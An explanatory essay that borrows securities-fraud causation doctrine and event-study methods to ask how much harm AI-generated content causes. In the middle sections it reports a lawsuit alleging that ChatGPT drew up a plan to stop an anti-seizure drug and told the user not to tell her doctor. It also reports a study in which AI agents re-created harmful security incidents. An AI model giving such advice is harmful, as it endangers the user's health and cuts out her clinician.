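# Measuring the real-world causal impact of AI-generated content with methods from securities litigation

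## What it means for a statement to cause harm

In securities litigation, investors sue over false statements that they say distorted the price of a share or bond and cost them money. Share prices move for many reasons, so American courts, and the economists who testify in them, have had to develop methods for deciding whether a particular statement moved a price and how much anyone lost as a result. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. People act on what AI models write, show and advise, and some of them come to harm, but it is often unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the model.

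In 1997 Dura Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, was selling an antibiotic and developing a spray device for asthma medicine. Investors later alleged in a securities suit that Dura had misled them about the device's chances of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On 24 February 1998 the company forecast lower revenue, citing slow antibiotic sales among other reasons but not mentioning the device. The shares lost about 47% the next day. Dura did not announce the FDA's refusal until that November. The shares then fell 21%, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher, but almost fully recovered within a week.

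The AI case concerns a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that his blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal upper limit is 7.3. He hallucinated, tried to escape, and spent three weeks in hospital. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online.

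In each case a loss followed a claim, but that order is only weak evidence that the claim caused the loss. Dura's shares might have fallen just as far if the company had never mentioned the spray device. The man might have found bromide through a search engine. Whether the claim caused the loss depends on what would have happened without the claim, which nobody observed.

### The but-for outcome

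Under what lawyers call the "but-for" test, a statement caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The but-for outcome is what would have happened without the statement or model output, and the harm caused is the difference between that outcome and the actual one. In AI research, *Counterfactual harm* (2022) formally defines harm by the same comparison.

Dura's investors argued that they had overpaid because the false claims had inflated the share price when they bought. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Broudo* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Suppose an investor pays $50 for a share that would have cost $45 without the falsehood, then sells it for $50 the next morning, while the truth is still hidden. She overpaid by $5 but lost nothing. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that securities suits exist to protect investors against "those economic losses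 that misrepresentations actually cause". The 47% fall in Dura's share price is not obviously such a loss, since it followed news about an antibiotic.

The but-for test depends on what "without the statement" means. For the man with bromism, the alternative might be no chatbot at all, a search engine, or a chatbot that asked why he wanted to know, as Eichenberger and colleagues presume a doctor would have done. He might have come to harm in some of these cases and not in others, so anyone measuring the harm has to specify the alternative. The test also gives an odd answer when two causes would each have been enough. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the test counts neither fire as a cause, even though together they burned the house down.

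Researchers can occasionally test what would have happened if events had gone differently. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-created incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had caused harm, and changed one element at a time. In the replications that each model repeated most, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions when nothing was changed. A note stating the relevant fact without its consequence lowered the range to 58% to 82%, and adding the consequence lowered harm for every model. With a neutral note of the same length in the same place, the range was 83% to 98%, so the interruption alone did not explain the drop. The rates are high because each model mostly repeated incidents in which it had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. The experiment explains why an agent did something harmful, not what a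 reader does after seeing a model's answer. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point, which they cannot do with a patient or with the stock market of February 1998.

### Confounding

When events can't be rerun, the usual substitute is to compare days with the statement to days without it, or users to non-users. Confounding occurs when another cause of the outcome accompanies the statement, so the comparison mixes their effects. The other cause was the antibiotic in Dura's case, and in the bromide case it was the man's wish to experiment on himself. He had studied nutrition in college, and his planned experiment gave him a reason both to question ChatGPT and to change his diet. If a survey found more strange diets among people who ask chatbots about food, it would partly be measuring that kind of curiosity.

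The timing of a statement can also confound estimates of its effect. When an industry is declining, a company in it has more reason to issue a reassuring statement, and the decline is also likely to hurt its shares. Lyu (2025) shows that the standard financial methods give biased estimates when the timing of events tracks market conditions, and that the bias is particularly severe in volatile periods and over long horizons.

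### The chain from output to loss

A statement can cause a loss in four steps. Someone sees the statement (exposure), comes to think something different because of it (belief), does something they would not otherwise have done (action), and is worse off as a result (loss). If any step is missing, the statement did not cause the loss by this route.

In the bromide case, three months of taking sodium bromide explains the man's blood test and psychosis, but the evidence of what ChatGPT told him is weak because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. The man recalled reading that bromide could be swapped for chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", in the doctors' words. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported that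 the chatbot had suggested the swap to him, a stronger claim than the doctors could establish.

A lawsuit filed in October 2026 has the opposite weakness, because exposure is hardly in doubt but causation is unproven. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the complaint over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) puts her use at more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT drew up a plan on 16 January to reduce her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on or about 12 February with a blood level of the drug far below the laboratory's stated range. The medical examiner's finding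 was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death.

People with epilepsy also die this way while taking their medicine, so Wan's death could have been a coincidence. *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* (Jiang, Varughese and Kothare, 2025) gives a rate of about 1.2 per 1,000 people per year, or roughly 1 in 11,000 over the 27 days between the plan and her death. Coincidence is therefore unlikely on average, but Wan's own risk may have been well above average, so we need to estimate how much stopping the drug raised it. *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in childhood* lists failure to take medication and living alone among the risk factors.

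Some algebra shows how doubts at two links combine. Call the ordinary risk *r*, and suppose that stopping the drug multiplies it by *k*. Suppose also that a person in this position would have stopped anyway, without the chatbot, with probability *q*. (Wan already worried that the drug was affecting her speech, and she had job interviews coming.) With the chatbot, the risk is *kr*. Without it, the risk is *qkr* + (1 − *q*)*r*. The share of such deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot is the difference between the two, divided by *kr*:

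(1 − *q*) × (*k* − 1)/*k*

If *k* were 4 and *q* were one half, stopping the drug would account for three quarters of these deaths and the chatbot for three eighths. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a case like hers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families' suits over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT are now before a San Francisco court. Doubts of this kind are likely to come up in many of those suits.

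### Why share prices are easier

An investor who sues over a false statement must, in principle, prove the same causal chain. The task is manageable because, according to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices in a busy market quickly reflect public news. Suppose a company announces something bad and its shares still trade at the old price. Anyone who has read the announcement can sell at that price before others react, and their selling pushes the price down until the opportunity is gone. Professional traders compete to do this, so the price adjusts quickly. The new price then reflects the combined reaction of many people, weighted by how much money each was willing to stake.

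This makes the causal chain much shorter, because nobody has to reconstruct what thousands of separate people saw and believed. Most people who bought Dura shares had probably never read about the spray device, but they paid a price set by traders who had. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court built a legal presumption on this reasoning. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, a Texas Law Review article, describes the result as a shift from the individual investor's decision to the market's.

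The data are also unusually good. The statement is public and dated, and the outcome is a single number, the share price, which the exchange has recorded before and after. Thousands of other stocks trade at the same time, and their movements give an estimate of what this one would have done anyway. Economists call the difference between its actual return and that estimate the abnormal return. The loss is already in dollars and is the same for every share of the same class.

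Efficiency in this sense is mostly about how quickly prices respond to news. At the Supreme Court's hearing of a later case, *Halliburton*, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether a study of price movements could distinguish a response to the facts from an irrational one, and counsel said that such studies were very effective at it. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* rejects this claim because such studies can show that a price change was highly unusual, but not whether it made sense. Economists and lawyers also dispute how efficient real markets are. Comparing a company's shares with others can mislead too, since news about one company moves its rivals' share prices. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD to show how bad news for one may lift the other, which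 can distort the estimate in either direction.

A chatbot's advice has almost none of these advantages. The conversation is usually private, each user gets a different answer, and no market price combines all users' reactions, so the case of the man with bromism provides only a single observation.

### What AI evaluations measure

AI researchers have mostly tested models, often before release, instead of tracing injuries back to them.

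A persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how far model output changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers typically ask participants how strongly they agree with a claim, have a random half read a model's argument or talk with the model, and then ask everyone again. Because the split is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the other half supplies the but-for outcome. This controls for confounding better than any study of share prices can. However, the participants have agreed to pay attention, and many such experiments measure only questionnaire answers.

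A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, for example in biology or cybersecurity. The test may be a set of expert questions about laboratory work with viruses, or a simulated company network for the model to break into. The score is often the share of questions or tasks the model gets right. Many of these tests involve no human user. They measure what a model can produce, which is the first link in the causal chain.

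Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If 30% of a group with the model complete a laboratory procedure, and 24% of a similar group with only the internet complete it, the uplift is 6 percentage points. The 30% alone is a poor measure of the model's effect, because most of those people would have completed the procedure without it. Uplift is the AI measure closest to the lawyers' but-for test.

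These results measure how a model responds when somebody asks, not how much harm its answers cause. Harm also depends on how many people ask, how many of them act on the answer, what other obstacles they face and how bad the consequences are. A model could score very well on a test of dangerous knowledge yet offer nothing that a library doesn't. Conversely, a harmful answer can pass a test. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so the answer that said so might have passed a test of factual accuracy.

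### Earlier work that joins the two fields

Nobody appears to have proposed using securities litigation methods to measure the harm AI outputs do to the people who rely on them, though some recent work comes close. The comparison between the two fields is the author's own.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches AI incidents to what the companies involved told investors in their securities filings, and suggests linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and stock returns as a next step. Those links would show whether an incident cost the company anything, but not how it harmed anyone else. The study found the same gap in the filings, which record the risks companies face and leave out the harms to other people.

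*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) runs an event study, a statistical test of whether an outcome moved unusually when a dated event occurred. Its events are 29 releases of leading AI models. From the trading day before a release to the day after, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1% on average, adjusted for the overall market. Releases suit the method because they are public and dated, but studying them doesn't measure the effect of any particular thing a model later wrote.

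Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine AI outputs more directly in *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, which studies AI-written posts on two investment forums. On one, Reddit's r/WallStreetBets, users turned to AI when small investors were already buying heavily, which confounds estimates of the posts' effect.

Watching the share price of the company whose model did the damage probably would not be a simple way to measure harm for most incidents. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of real failures of language-model applications, found that the main damage to the organisations running them was to their reputation. Financial loss was the main damage in only two cases.

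## What courts require before accepting that a statement moved a price

American investors who sue over false statements usually rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under section 10(b) of a 1934 law, the Securities Exchange Act. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2014) listed what they have to prove: a material falsehood or omission, intent to deceive, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss and loss causation. Materiality, reliance, loss causation and the amount of damages, unlike intent, all relate to the share price, and the price evidence differs for each.

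What courts require also depends on the stage of the case. To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint must generally describe the alleged fraud in specific detail, although on loss causation the federal appeals court in New York requires only facts that make the claim plausible. At class certification, a judge decides whether one investor may sue on behalf of thousands. By then, the investors must show with evidence that the questions they have in common outweigh the individual ones. Courts leave everything else to the "merits" stage, which few cases reach because most of those that aren't dismissed settle first.

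### Materiality

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In 1977 and 1978, while another company was discussing buying it, Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price too low.

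In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For an uncertain event, such as a merger, a court weighs how likely it is against how much it would matter. The justices declined to give a formula, but this is close to calculating an expected value. A one-in-five chance of an offer $20 above the market price is worth about $4 a share, so a shareholder would want to know about it before selling.

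The materiality test concerns what a reasonable investor would think, so investors who sue can in principle meet it without evidence that the price moved. Economists use a narrower concept, calling news value-relevant if it changes beliefs about the size, risk or timing of a company's future cash flows. *Testing the Limits of Fraud-on-the-Market* (Roper, Maloney and colleagues, 2026), a review by the consultancy Brattle, points out that a fact can be legally material without being value-relevant, in which case nobody should expect the price to react.

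### Reliance and the *Basic* presumption

Traditionally, an investor proved reliance by showing that he knew of the statement and traded because of it. Hardly anyone who buys on a stock exchange can do that. Even an investor who had read Basic's denials would have had to prove what he would have done if the company had told the truth. And if thousands of investors each had to prove reliance, the individual questions would outweigh the common ones, and they could not sue as a class.

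The Court's solution was a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court accepts unless the other side disproves it. The justices adopted it by a vote of four to two. To use the presumption, investors must show that the statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that they bought or sold shares after the false statement and before the truth came out.

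Roberts later explained that this is two presumptions. If a public, material falsehood enters an efficient market, the court presumes that it affected the price. If an investor then trades at the market price, the court presumes that he relied on the falsehood, whether or not he had heard of it. The first presumption substitutes for direct proof of price impact, which is the difference between the actual price and the but-for price. Investors can therefore get a class certified without measuring the disputed statement's price impact.

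That makes market efficiency very important. Judges usually assess it using five factors from *Cammer v. Bloom*, a 1989 decision of the federal district court in New Jersey. The first four are how much of the stock trades each week, how many analysts follow the company, how many dealers make a market in the shares, and whether the company qualifies for a short SEC registration form meant for established issuers. The fifth is whether the price has responded promptly to unexpected news. Many courts add three more from *Krogman v. Sterritt* (2001): the company's total market value, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the proportion of shares that insiders do not hold.

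Only the fifth *Cammer* factor is evidence that prices actually respond to news, and experts often support it with an event study. The other four describe a market in which prices should respond. The economist Eugene Fama, whom Roper and colleagues quote, thought that each event study supports efficiency for only one kind of news, so many studies are needed to show that a market is efficient. Courts require much less evidence. In a 2025 case over Waste Management's bonds, the company objected that the investors' expert had examined too few events. The judge agreed that the study had limited value as proof of efficiency but still certified the class. The choice of events also matters, because an expert who picks days on which the price is already known to have jumped will find that the price responds to news.

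### Who has to prove price impact, and when

Investors accused Halliburton, an oil services company, of misstating its asbestos liabilities, its construction revenue and the benefits of a merger between 1999 and 2001. The lower courts refused to certify a class because the investors had not shown loss causation, meaning that the falsehood, and not something else, caused their loss. The Supreme Court reversed in 2011 (*Halliburton I*), reasoning that whether investors relied on a falsehood when they bought shares is a separate question from whether it later cost them money.

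Halliburton then used the same evidence to argue that its statements had never affected the price, so the *Basic* presumption did not apply. The lower courts said this argument belonged at trial, but in 2014 the Supreme Court let defendants make it before class certification (*Halliburton II*).

Roberts gave an example to show why the lower courts' rule made no sense. Suppose a company submits a study of six events, including the alleged falsehood, to show that the market for its shares is inefficient. The judge finds that the market is efficient overall but that the falsehood did not move the price. Under the old rule, the judge would have had to certify the class despite evidence that the price effect that justifies certification was absent.

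Halliburton had asked the Court to go further and abandon the presumption, arguing that economists no longer believed markets were as efficient as *Basic* assumed, or at least to make investors prove price impact directly. Roberts refused both requests. He read *Basic* as needing only the modest premise that market professionals generally take account of important public statements and so affect prices. Even a price that is inaccurate in many ways can respond to a false statement. Three justices, led by Clarence Thomas, would have overruled *Basic*.

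In *Amgen* (2013), which came between the two Halliburton decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that investors need not prove materiality before certification, even though materiality is one of the conditions for the presumption. Proof is unnecessary at that stage because if the statement turns out to be immaterial, every investor's claim fails at once and no individual questions are left to try. By contrast, if the statement merely had no price impact, an investor who had read it could still try to prove that he relied on it, and the case would break up into thousands of separate ones.

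Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Gives More Tools for Defendants to Challenge Class Certification* reports that the Court in 2021 required defendants to prove a lack of price impact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Six justices joined that part of the decision, according to Willamette Law Online's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Shareholders of the bank Goldman Sachs said that statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first" had kept the share price inflated until the SEC sued the bank over a conflict of interest. Goldman argued that it only had to produce some evidence against price impact, after which the shareholders would have to prove it. The Court also told judges to consider how generic a statement is and how well it matches the later news that supposedly corrected it.

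The justices thought the burden would rarely decide a case, because it matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. They may have underestimated its importance. Share prices are noisy, so a study can find no clear movement even when a statement did affect the price. Because the defendant bears the burden, such a study may not be enough to defeat the presumption. If investors had to prove price impact, the same study could leave them unable to do so.

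### Truth on the market

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that investors already knew the truth, so the false statement could not affect the price. Lawyers call this the truth-on-the-market defence, and it comes from *Basic*. If the professionals who dealt in Basic's shares had known about the merger talks, or if credible news of the talks had reached the market, the denials would have stopped distorting the price. The presumption would then fail even if some shareholders still believed the denials, because it depends on the price rather than on individual shareholders' beliefs.

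Boeing used the defence with some success in 2025. Investors said that the company had hidden safety risks in its aircraft. The district court examined what was public at each point and concluded that the relevant facts had come out before the last of the supposed corrections. It shortened the period for which investors could claim. (An appeal court later reversed the certification of the class because of the investors' damages method.)

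ASP Isotopes, a company with plans to enrich uranium, made a similar argument and lost. It said the news that allegedly exposed its false statements had only repeated its own earlier warnings. The judge agreed that the warnings existed, but found that later statements had "superseded, contradicted, or undermined" them by suggesting the company had overcome the risks. An earlier disclosure helps the defendant only if the market still believes it when the investors trade.

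Other judges have put off deciding whether investors already knew the truth. That question bears on price impact, which a court must consider before certification, but also on materiality, which *Amgen* leaves until later. In the case against DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, a magistrate judge called the defence "particularly persuasive" but still deferred it. In the case against Natera, a genetic testing company, another magistrate judge ruled that the defence concerns materiality, whatever the company calls it. Evidence that would shorten a class period in one court can therefore have no effect until trial in another.

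### How often rebuttal works

Roper and colleagues reviewed the 18 non-settlement orders in which federal district courts ruled on class certification in securities cases in 2025. The courts granted certification in full in 12 and in part in six.

Defendants disputed price impact in 11 of the 18 cases. They succeeded for some of the statements in three, which concerned Boeing, the oil producer Concho, and Goldman Sachs's dealings with the Malaysian state fund 1MDB. In each, they succeeded by arguing that the later correction did not match the false statement. Defendants disputed market efficiency in six cases, but no court limited a class on that ground.

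Judges found other kinds of economic evidence unpersuasive. Goldman's expert found that the share price had not reacted on earlier days when news similar to the hidden truth came out. This is a sensible way to estimate the but-for price, but the magistrate judge found that none of the earlier news had revealed the fact at issue, which was what Goldman might have known about the misconduct. Cassava Sciences, a drug company, and Nikola, a truck maker, pointed out that stock analysts had not changed their valuations after the supposed corrections, but neither company persuaded the court.

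Eighteen orders is a small sample, and cases that settled before a ruling may have differed from these. Roper also testified as an expert in the Nikola case. Still, the orders show fairly clearly that judges were more willing to compare the content of two statements than to resolve a dispute between economists. Defendants sometimes win outright. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026) reports that a Texas magistrate judge recommended denying certification altogether in a case against the software company CS Disco, after finding that the defendants had rebutted any presumption of reliance.

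### Loss causation and damages

To show reliance, an investor must show, roughly, that she would not have made the trade on those terms without the fraud. She must also connect the fraud to her loss. Judge Guido Calabresi (2026), in *Huey v. Anavex Life Sciences Corporation*, explained the difference with a Pennsylvania case from 1899, in which a storm blew a tree onto a speeding trolley car. At a lawful speed the car would not have been under the tree, so the speeding was a but-for cause of the accident. But the law generally also requires a "causal link", meaning that the wrongful act made this kind of harm more likely, and speeding does not make trees more likely to fall.

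Someone who buys a stock because of a lie and then loses half her money in a general crash would have kept the money if she had never bought, but the lie did not make the crash any more likely. In securities cases, reliance covers but-for causation, while loss causation covers whether the lie is causally linked to the loss and whether that link is close enough to justify liability.

In *Dura*, the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot establish loss causation merely by showing that the price was inflated when they bought. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had accepted that showing. The Supreme Court reasoned that a buyer who overpays may resell at the same inflated price. Even if she sells later at a lower price, the drop may reflect a weaker economy, trouble in the industry or other news about the company. Justice Breyer did not want securities suits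 to become "broad insurance against market losses".

Plaintiffs usually show that a statement moved a price by pointing to a fall when the truth emerged, though other evidence may be possible. Merritt Fox, a law professor at Columbia, argued after *Dura* that an investor who bought just after the false statement and still held the shares when the company admitted the falsehood can sometimes prove her loss in other ways. He thought it might be right to bar suits by investors who cannot do so if the price did not drop after the admission.

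The usual measure of damages, the out-of-pocket formula, follows the same logic. An investor's damages per share are the inflation in the price when she bought, minus the inflation when she sold. Suppose a lie adds $5 to the price. A buyer who sells while the market still believes the lie recovers nothing, because she passes the full $5 on to the next buyer. If enough of the truth has come out to remove half the inflation by the time she sells, she recovers $2.50, and if all the inflation is gone, she recovers $5. To apply the formula, investors have to estimate the inflation for every day on which they bought or sold. Defendants in 13 of the 18 cases from 2025 argued that investors had not shown how they would make these estimates, but no district court limited a class on that basis.

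### A delayed loss in a falling market

Judges may look closely at daily prices even before any expert has testified, as *Huey v. Anavex* shows. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York and neighbouring states, decided the case on 26 June 2026. Anavex Life Sciences was testing a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder of the nervous system. Trials of such drugs usually compare patients' symptom scores at the start and end. Anavex also counted scores from the middle of the trial, so a drug could look effective even if patients ended up no better than they began.

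On 2 February 2023 the company announced that it had received the FDA's input on its measures. Quintessa Huey, a shareholder, alleged that this announcement falsely implied that the FDA had approved the unusual measure. On the morning of 7 February the chief executive told analysts that the new trial would not use it. For the appeal, the judges assumed that the announcement was misleading and treated the chief executive's statement as the corrective disclosure, which is the news that reveals the truth hidden by an earlier false statement.

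| Trading day (2023) | Anavex closing price | Change | Nasdaq Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | $11.11 | | |
| 7 February (correction) | $11.75 | +5.8% | Up |
| 8 February | $10.93 | −7.0% | Down, but up 0.2% over the two days |
| 9 February | $10.41 | −4.8% | −1.0% |

Huey attributed the falls on 8 and 9 February to the correction. Calabresi looked at the first two days together. The shares lost only 1.6% from 6 to 8 February while the index barely moved, so he thought the loss did not really begin until the 9th. By then investors had known the news for two days, and the rest of the market was falling too.

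The trial judge had ruled that the claim failed because the price rose on the day of the correction. The appeal judges rejected any fixed rule that the price must drop that day. Calabresi wrote that shareholders have lost something if their company's share price stays flat while the rest of the market rises sharply. But an investor whose loss comes late must now explain the delay in her complaint. If the market fell at the same time, she must also give some reason to think that the correction caused her loss. Sometimes the explanation for a delay is obvious, as when a company releases bad news one minute before trading closes for the weekend. Huey gave no explanation in her complaint. On appeal she argued that the announcement was technical and that investors had needed time to understand it, but the judges said she had raised this argument too late and had not supported it well enough.

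The figures leave some doubt about the result. Over all three days the shares fell about 6.3% and the index about 0.8%, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. But the shares had just moved 5.8% and 7.0% on consecutive days, so the 3.8-point gap on the 9th may have been normal for this stock. Settling that would require an event study, but Calabresi wrote that trial judges should not attempt one at this stage.

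Huey also could not rely on a much larger fall, from $9.31 to $6.05 (35%), after Anavex announced on 2 January 2024 that the clinical trial had failed. The court did not count this fall because the statement about the FDA had been fully corrected eleven months earlier. The trial judge had already rejected the broader claim that Anavex had lied about the strength of its data.

In *Second Circuit Expands Loss Causation Pleading Requirements*, a commentary from the law firm Skadden, Restey and Ganesh think the ruling significantly increases what investors must plead. They also list questions it leaves open, such as whether an immediate price fall is enough if the whole market fell that day, and whether a late fall is enough if the market did not.

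To explain a late price reaction, investors have to argue that the market was slow to absorb the news. The more convincing that argument is, the more it may weaken their claim to the presumption of reliance, which depends on an efficient market that absorbs news quickly. Calabresi acknowledged this problem in a footnote.

### Meme stocks

Market efficiency is even harder to prove for meme stocks, whose prices rise on enthusiasm in online forums more than on news about the business. Trial courts have split, according to the law firm Dechert. In 2023 a Florida judge refused to certify a class of investors who had sued the trading platform Robinhood for restricting purchases of GameStop and similar shares. The investors had argued that the restrictions made the market inefficient, so they could not also claim the *Basic* presumption, which requires an efficient market.

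A case over the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond had the same outcome in 2024. Ryan Cohen, a large shareholder, had posted a moon emoji in response to a critical article about the company, which his followers allegedly read as a signal to buy. The price soared, then collapsed after it emerged that he had sold his whole stake. The judge found that the stock was in a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a share must buy it back at rising prices, and that the price no longer reflected information about the company's value. The judge would have rejected the class even without this finding, because the evidence showed no statistically significant effect of the post on the price.

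Other judges have kept to the usual list of factors. A Michigan court found in 2024 that two days of meme trading did not make the market for Rocket Companies stock inefficient over a two-month class period, though it refused certification for other reasons. A Texas court applied the *Cammer* and *Krogman* factors and certified the class in a case against Cassava Sciences, which was developing an Alzheimer's drug. The judge saw no legal basis for treating meme stocks differently, and also noted that Cassava's own expert had never called the company's stock a meme stock.

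The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief In re Cassava Sciences Inc Securities Litigation* criticized that decision as mechanical. It argued that high trading volume and wide analyst coverage prove little about a stock whose buyers ignore information. The objection is reasonable, since a frenzy can raise a stock's score on several *Cammer* factors while making its price less informative. But a frenzied market can still react to a lie, perhaps more strongly than a calm one. If courts refuse the *Basic* presumption whenever hype drives trading, investors will lose their class actions in the markets where false statements may do the most damage. The judge in the Bed Bath & Beyond case recognized this danger and warned that the ruling did not permit fraudsters to exploit short squeezes. Direct evidence that a particular statement moved the price would be more useful than a general finding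 of market efficiency, but the presumption requires the general finding.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, agreed to hear Cassava's appeal and could issue the first appellate ruling on the subject. In December 2025, Reuters' *Cassava Sciences Settles Securities Class Action for $31.25 Million* reported that the company had agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The investors asked the trial judge for preliminary approval the following June. Eslinger's *Cassava Investors Ink $31M Drug Suit Deal Alongside Appeal* (2026) noted that a reversal on appeal could still upend the deal. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

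## How an event study measures a price reaction

An event study is the usual way to get direct evidence that a particular piece of news moved a share price. It tests whether the price moved more than it normally does in a day, after allowing for movements in the rest of the market. The economists Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll set the pattern in 1969 with a paper on stock splits. Between 1974 and 2000, five finance journals alone published 565 papers containing event studies (Baker 2016, *Single-Firm Event Studies, Securities Fraud, and Financial Crisis*).

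Academic studies usually average the reactions of many companies, which cancels out much of the noise. If daily noise has a standard deviation of 2% for one company, the average over 100 unrelated companies has a standard deviation of 0.2%. A securities suit usually concerns one company and a few days, so very little of the noise cancels out and small effects are hard to detect. Technical choices that hardly matter in academic work can then determine the result.

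### The five steps

*The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, by the law professors Jill Fisch, Jonah Gelbach and Jonathan Klick, divides the procedure into five steps:

1. Choose the date on which the news became public.
2. Calculate the share's actual return (its percentage price change) on that date.
3. Estimate the return that market and industry movements would have led one to expect.
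4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one to get the abnormal return.
5. Test whether the abnormal return is too large to put down to ordinary variation.

For the third step, most experts use the market model:

*R* = *α* + *βM* + *ε*

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day and *M* is the return on a market index. Alpha (*α*) is the share's expected return when the market is flat, and beta (*β*) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. The last term, *ε*, is the part of the return that the market does not explain. The economist estimates alpha and beta by ordinary regression over a series of other days, called the estimation window. In Baker's example, a share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5. If the market falls by 1%, the share's expected return is −1.5%. If the share falls by 4% that day, its abnormal return is −2.5%.

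One cruder version subtracts the market's return from the share's, which amounts to setting alpha to zero and beta to 1. Judge Calabresi did roughly this when he compared Anavex's shares with the Nasdaq index. The method works badly for a share that usually moves much more or much less than the market.

In a fraud case, the estimation window usually ends before the first alleged falsehood so that the fraud cannot distort the estimate of normal behaviour. Academic researchers sometimes also use data from after the event, but in a lawsuit those data may reflect the truth coming out. The method also requires a share that trades nearly every day and an event date that the parties can establish with confidence.

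### Six announcements by Halliburton

By 2015 the dispute over class certification in the Halliburton case had narrowed to six days on which the company had allegedly revealed the truth about its asbestos liabilities and other matters. The experts studied those dates rather than the dates of the alleged false statements because the statements had mostly confirmed what investors already believed, so nobody expected them to make the price jump.

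Fisch and colleagues ran their own study of the six days. Halliburton's expert had compared the shares with an index of energy companies. The investors' expert objected that oil refiners dominated that index, whereas Halliburton provides services to the industry, and he added an index of companies that analysts regarded as its peers. The professors used both indexes, plus a third for engineering and construction firms. They fitted the model to 593 days between July 1999 and December 2001, leaving out the six event days, and got this equation, plus a constant close to zero:

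expected return = 0.903 × peers + 0.210 × energy + 0.033 × construction

Halliburton's shares therefore moved almost one for one with those of its peers. The construction index added practically nothing.

| Date | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2001 | Maryland verdict | −42.4% | +0.3% | −42.7% |
| 9 August 2001 | More detail on asbestos claims | −4.5% | +0.6% | −5.1% |
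| 4 December 2001 | Texas judgment and three others | −0.7% | +2.9% | −3.6% |
| 21 December 2000 | $120 million charge | −2.0% | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| 30 October 2001 | Mississippi verdict | −5.2% | −4.3% | −0.9% |
| 28 June 2001 | Another firm's request for help with asbestos claims | −3.8% | −3.1% | −0.8% |

(The 0.1-point discrepancy in the last row is due to rounding.) After the adjustment, the fall on 4 December is larger than the fall on 30 October, though the unadjusted fall was smaller. The shares fell by 5.2% on 30 October, but similar companies were falling too, and only 0.9 points of the drop remain unexplained. On 4 December they fell by 0.7% when they should have risen by almost 3%.

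The two sides also argued about which days to leave out of the estimation window. The investors' expert excluded all 35 dates mentioned in the complaint or an earlier expert report. The court sided with Halliburton, whose expert kept every day that was not an alleged correction. The choice matters because any day left in the window counts as ordinary noise. Putting 7 December alone back into the professors' sample would raise the standard deviation of the abnormal returns from 1.745% to about 2.5%, and 4 December would then no longer look unusual.

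### Setting the threshold

Abnormal returns vary even on days without news. The economist therefore assumes that the news had no effect (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often ordinary variation would produce an abnormal return at least as large as the one observed. Courts and experts generally call a result statistically significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

If abnormal returns are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. For Halliburton, that gives a threshold, or critical value, of 1.96 × 1.745% = 3.42%. The abnormal return exceeds this threshold in absolute value on three of the six days (7 December, 9 August and 4 December).

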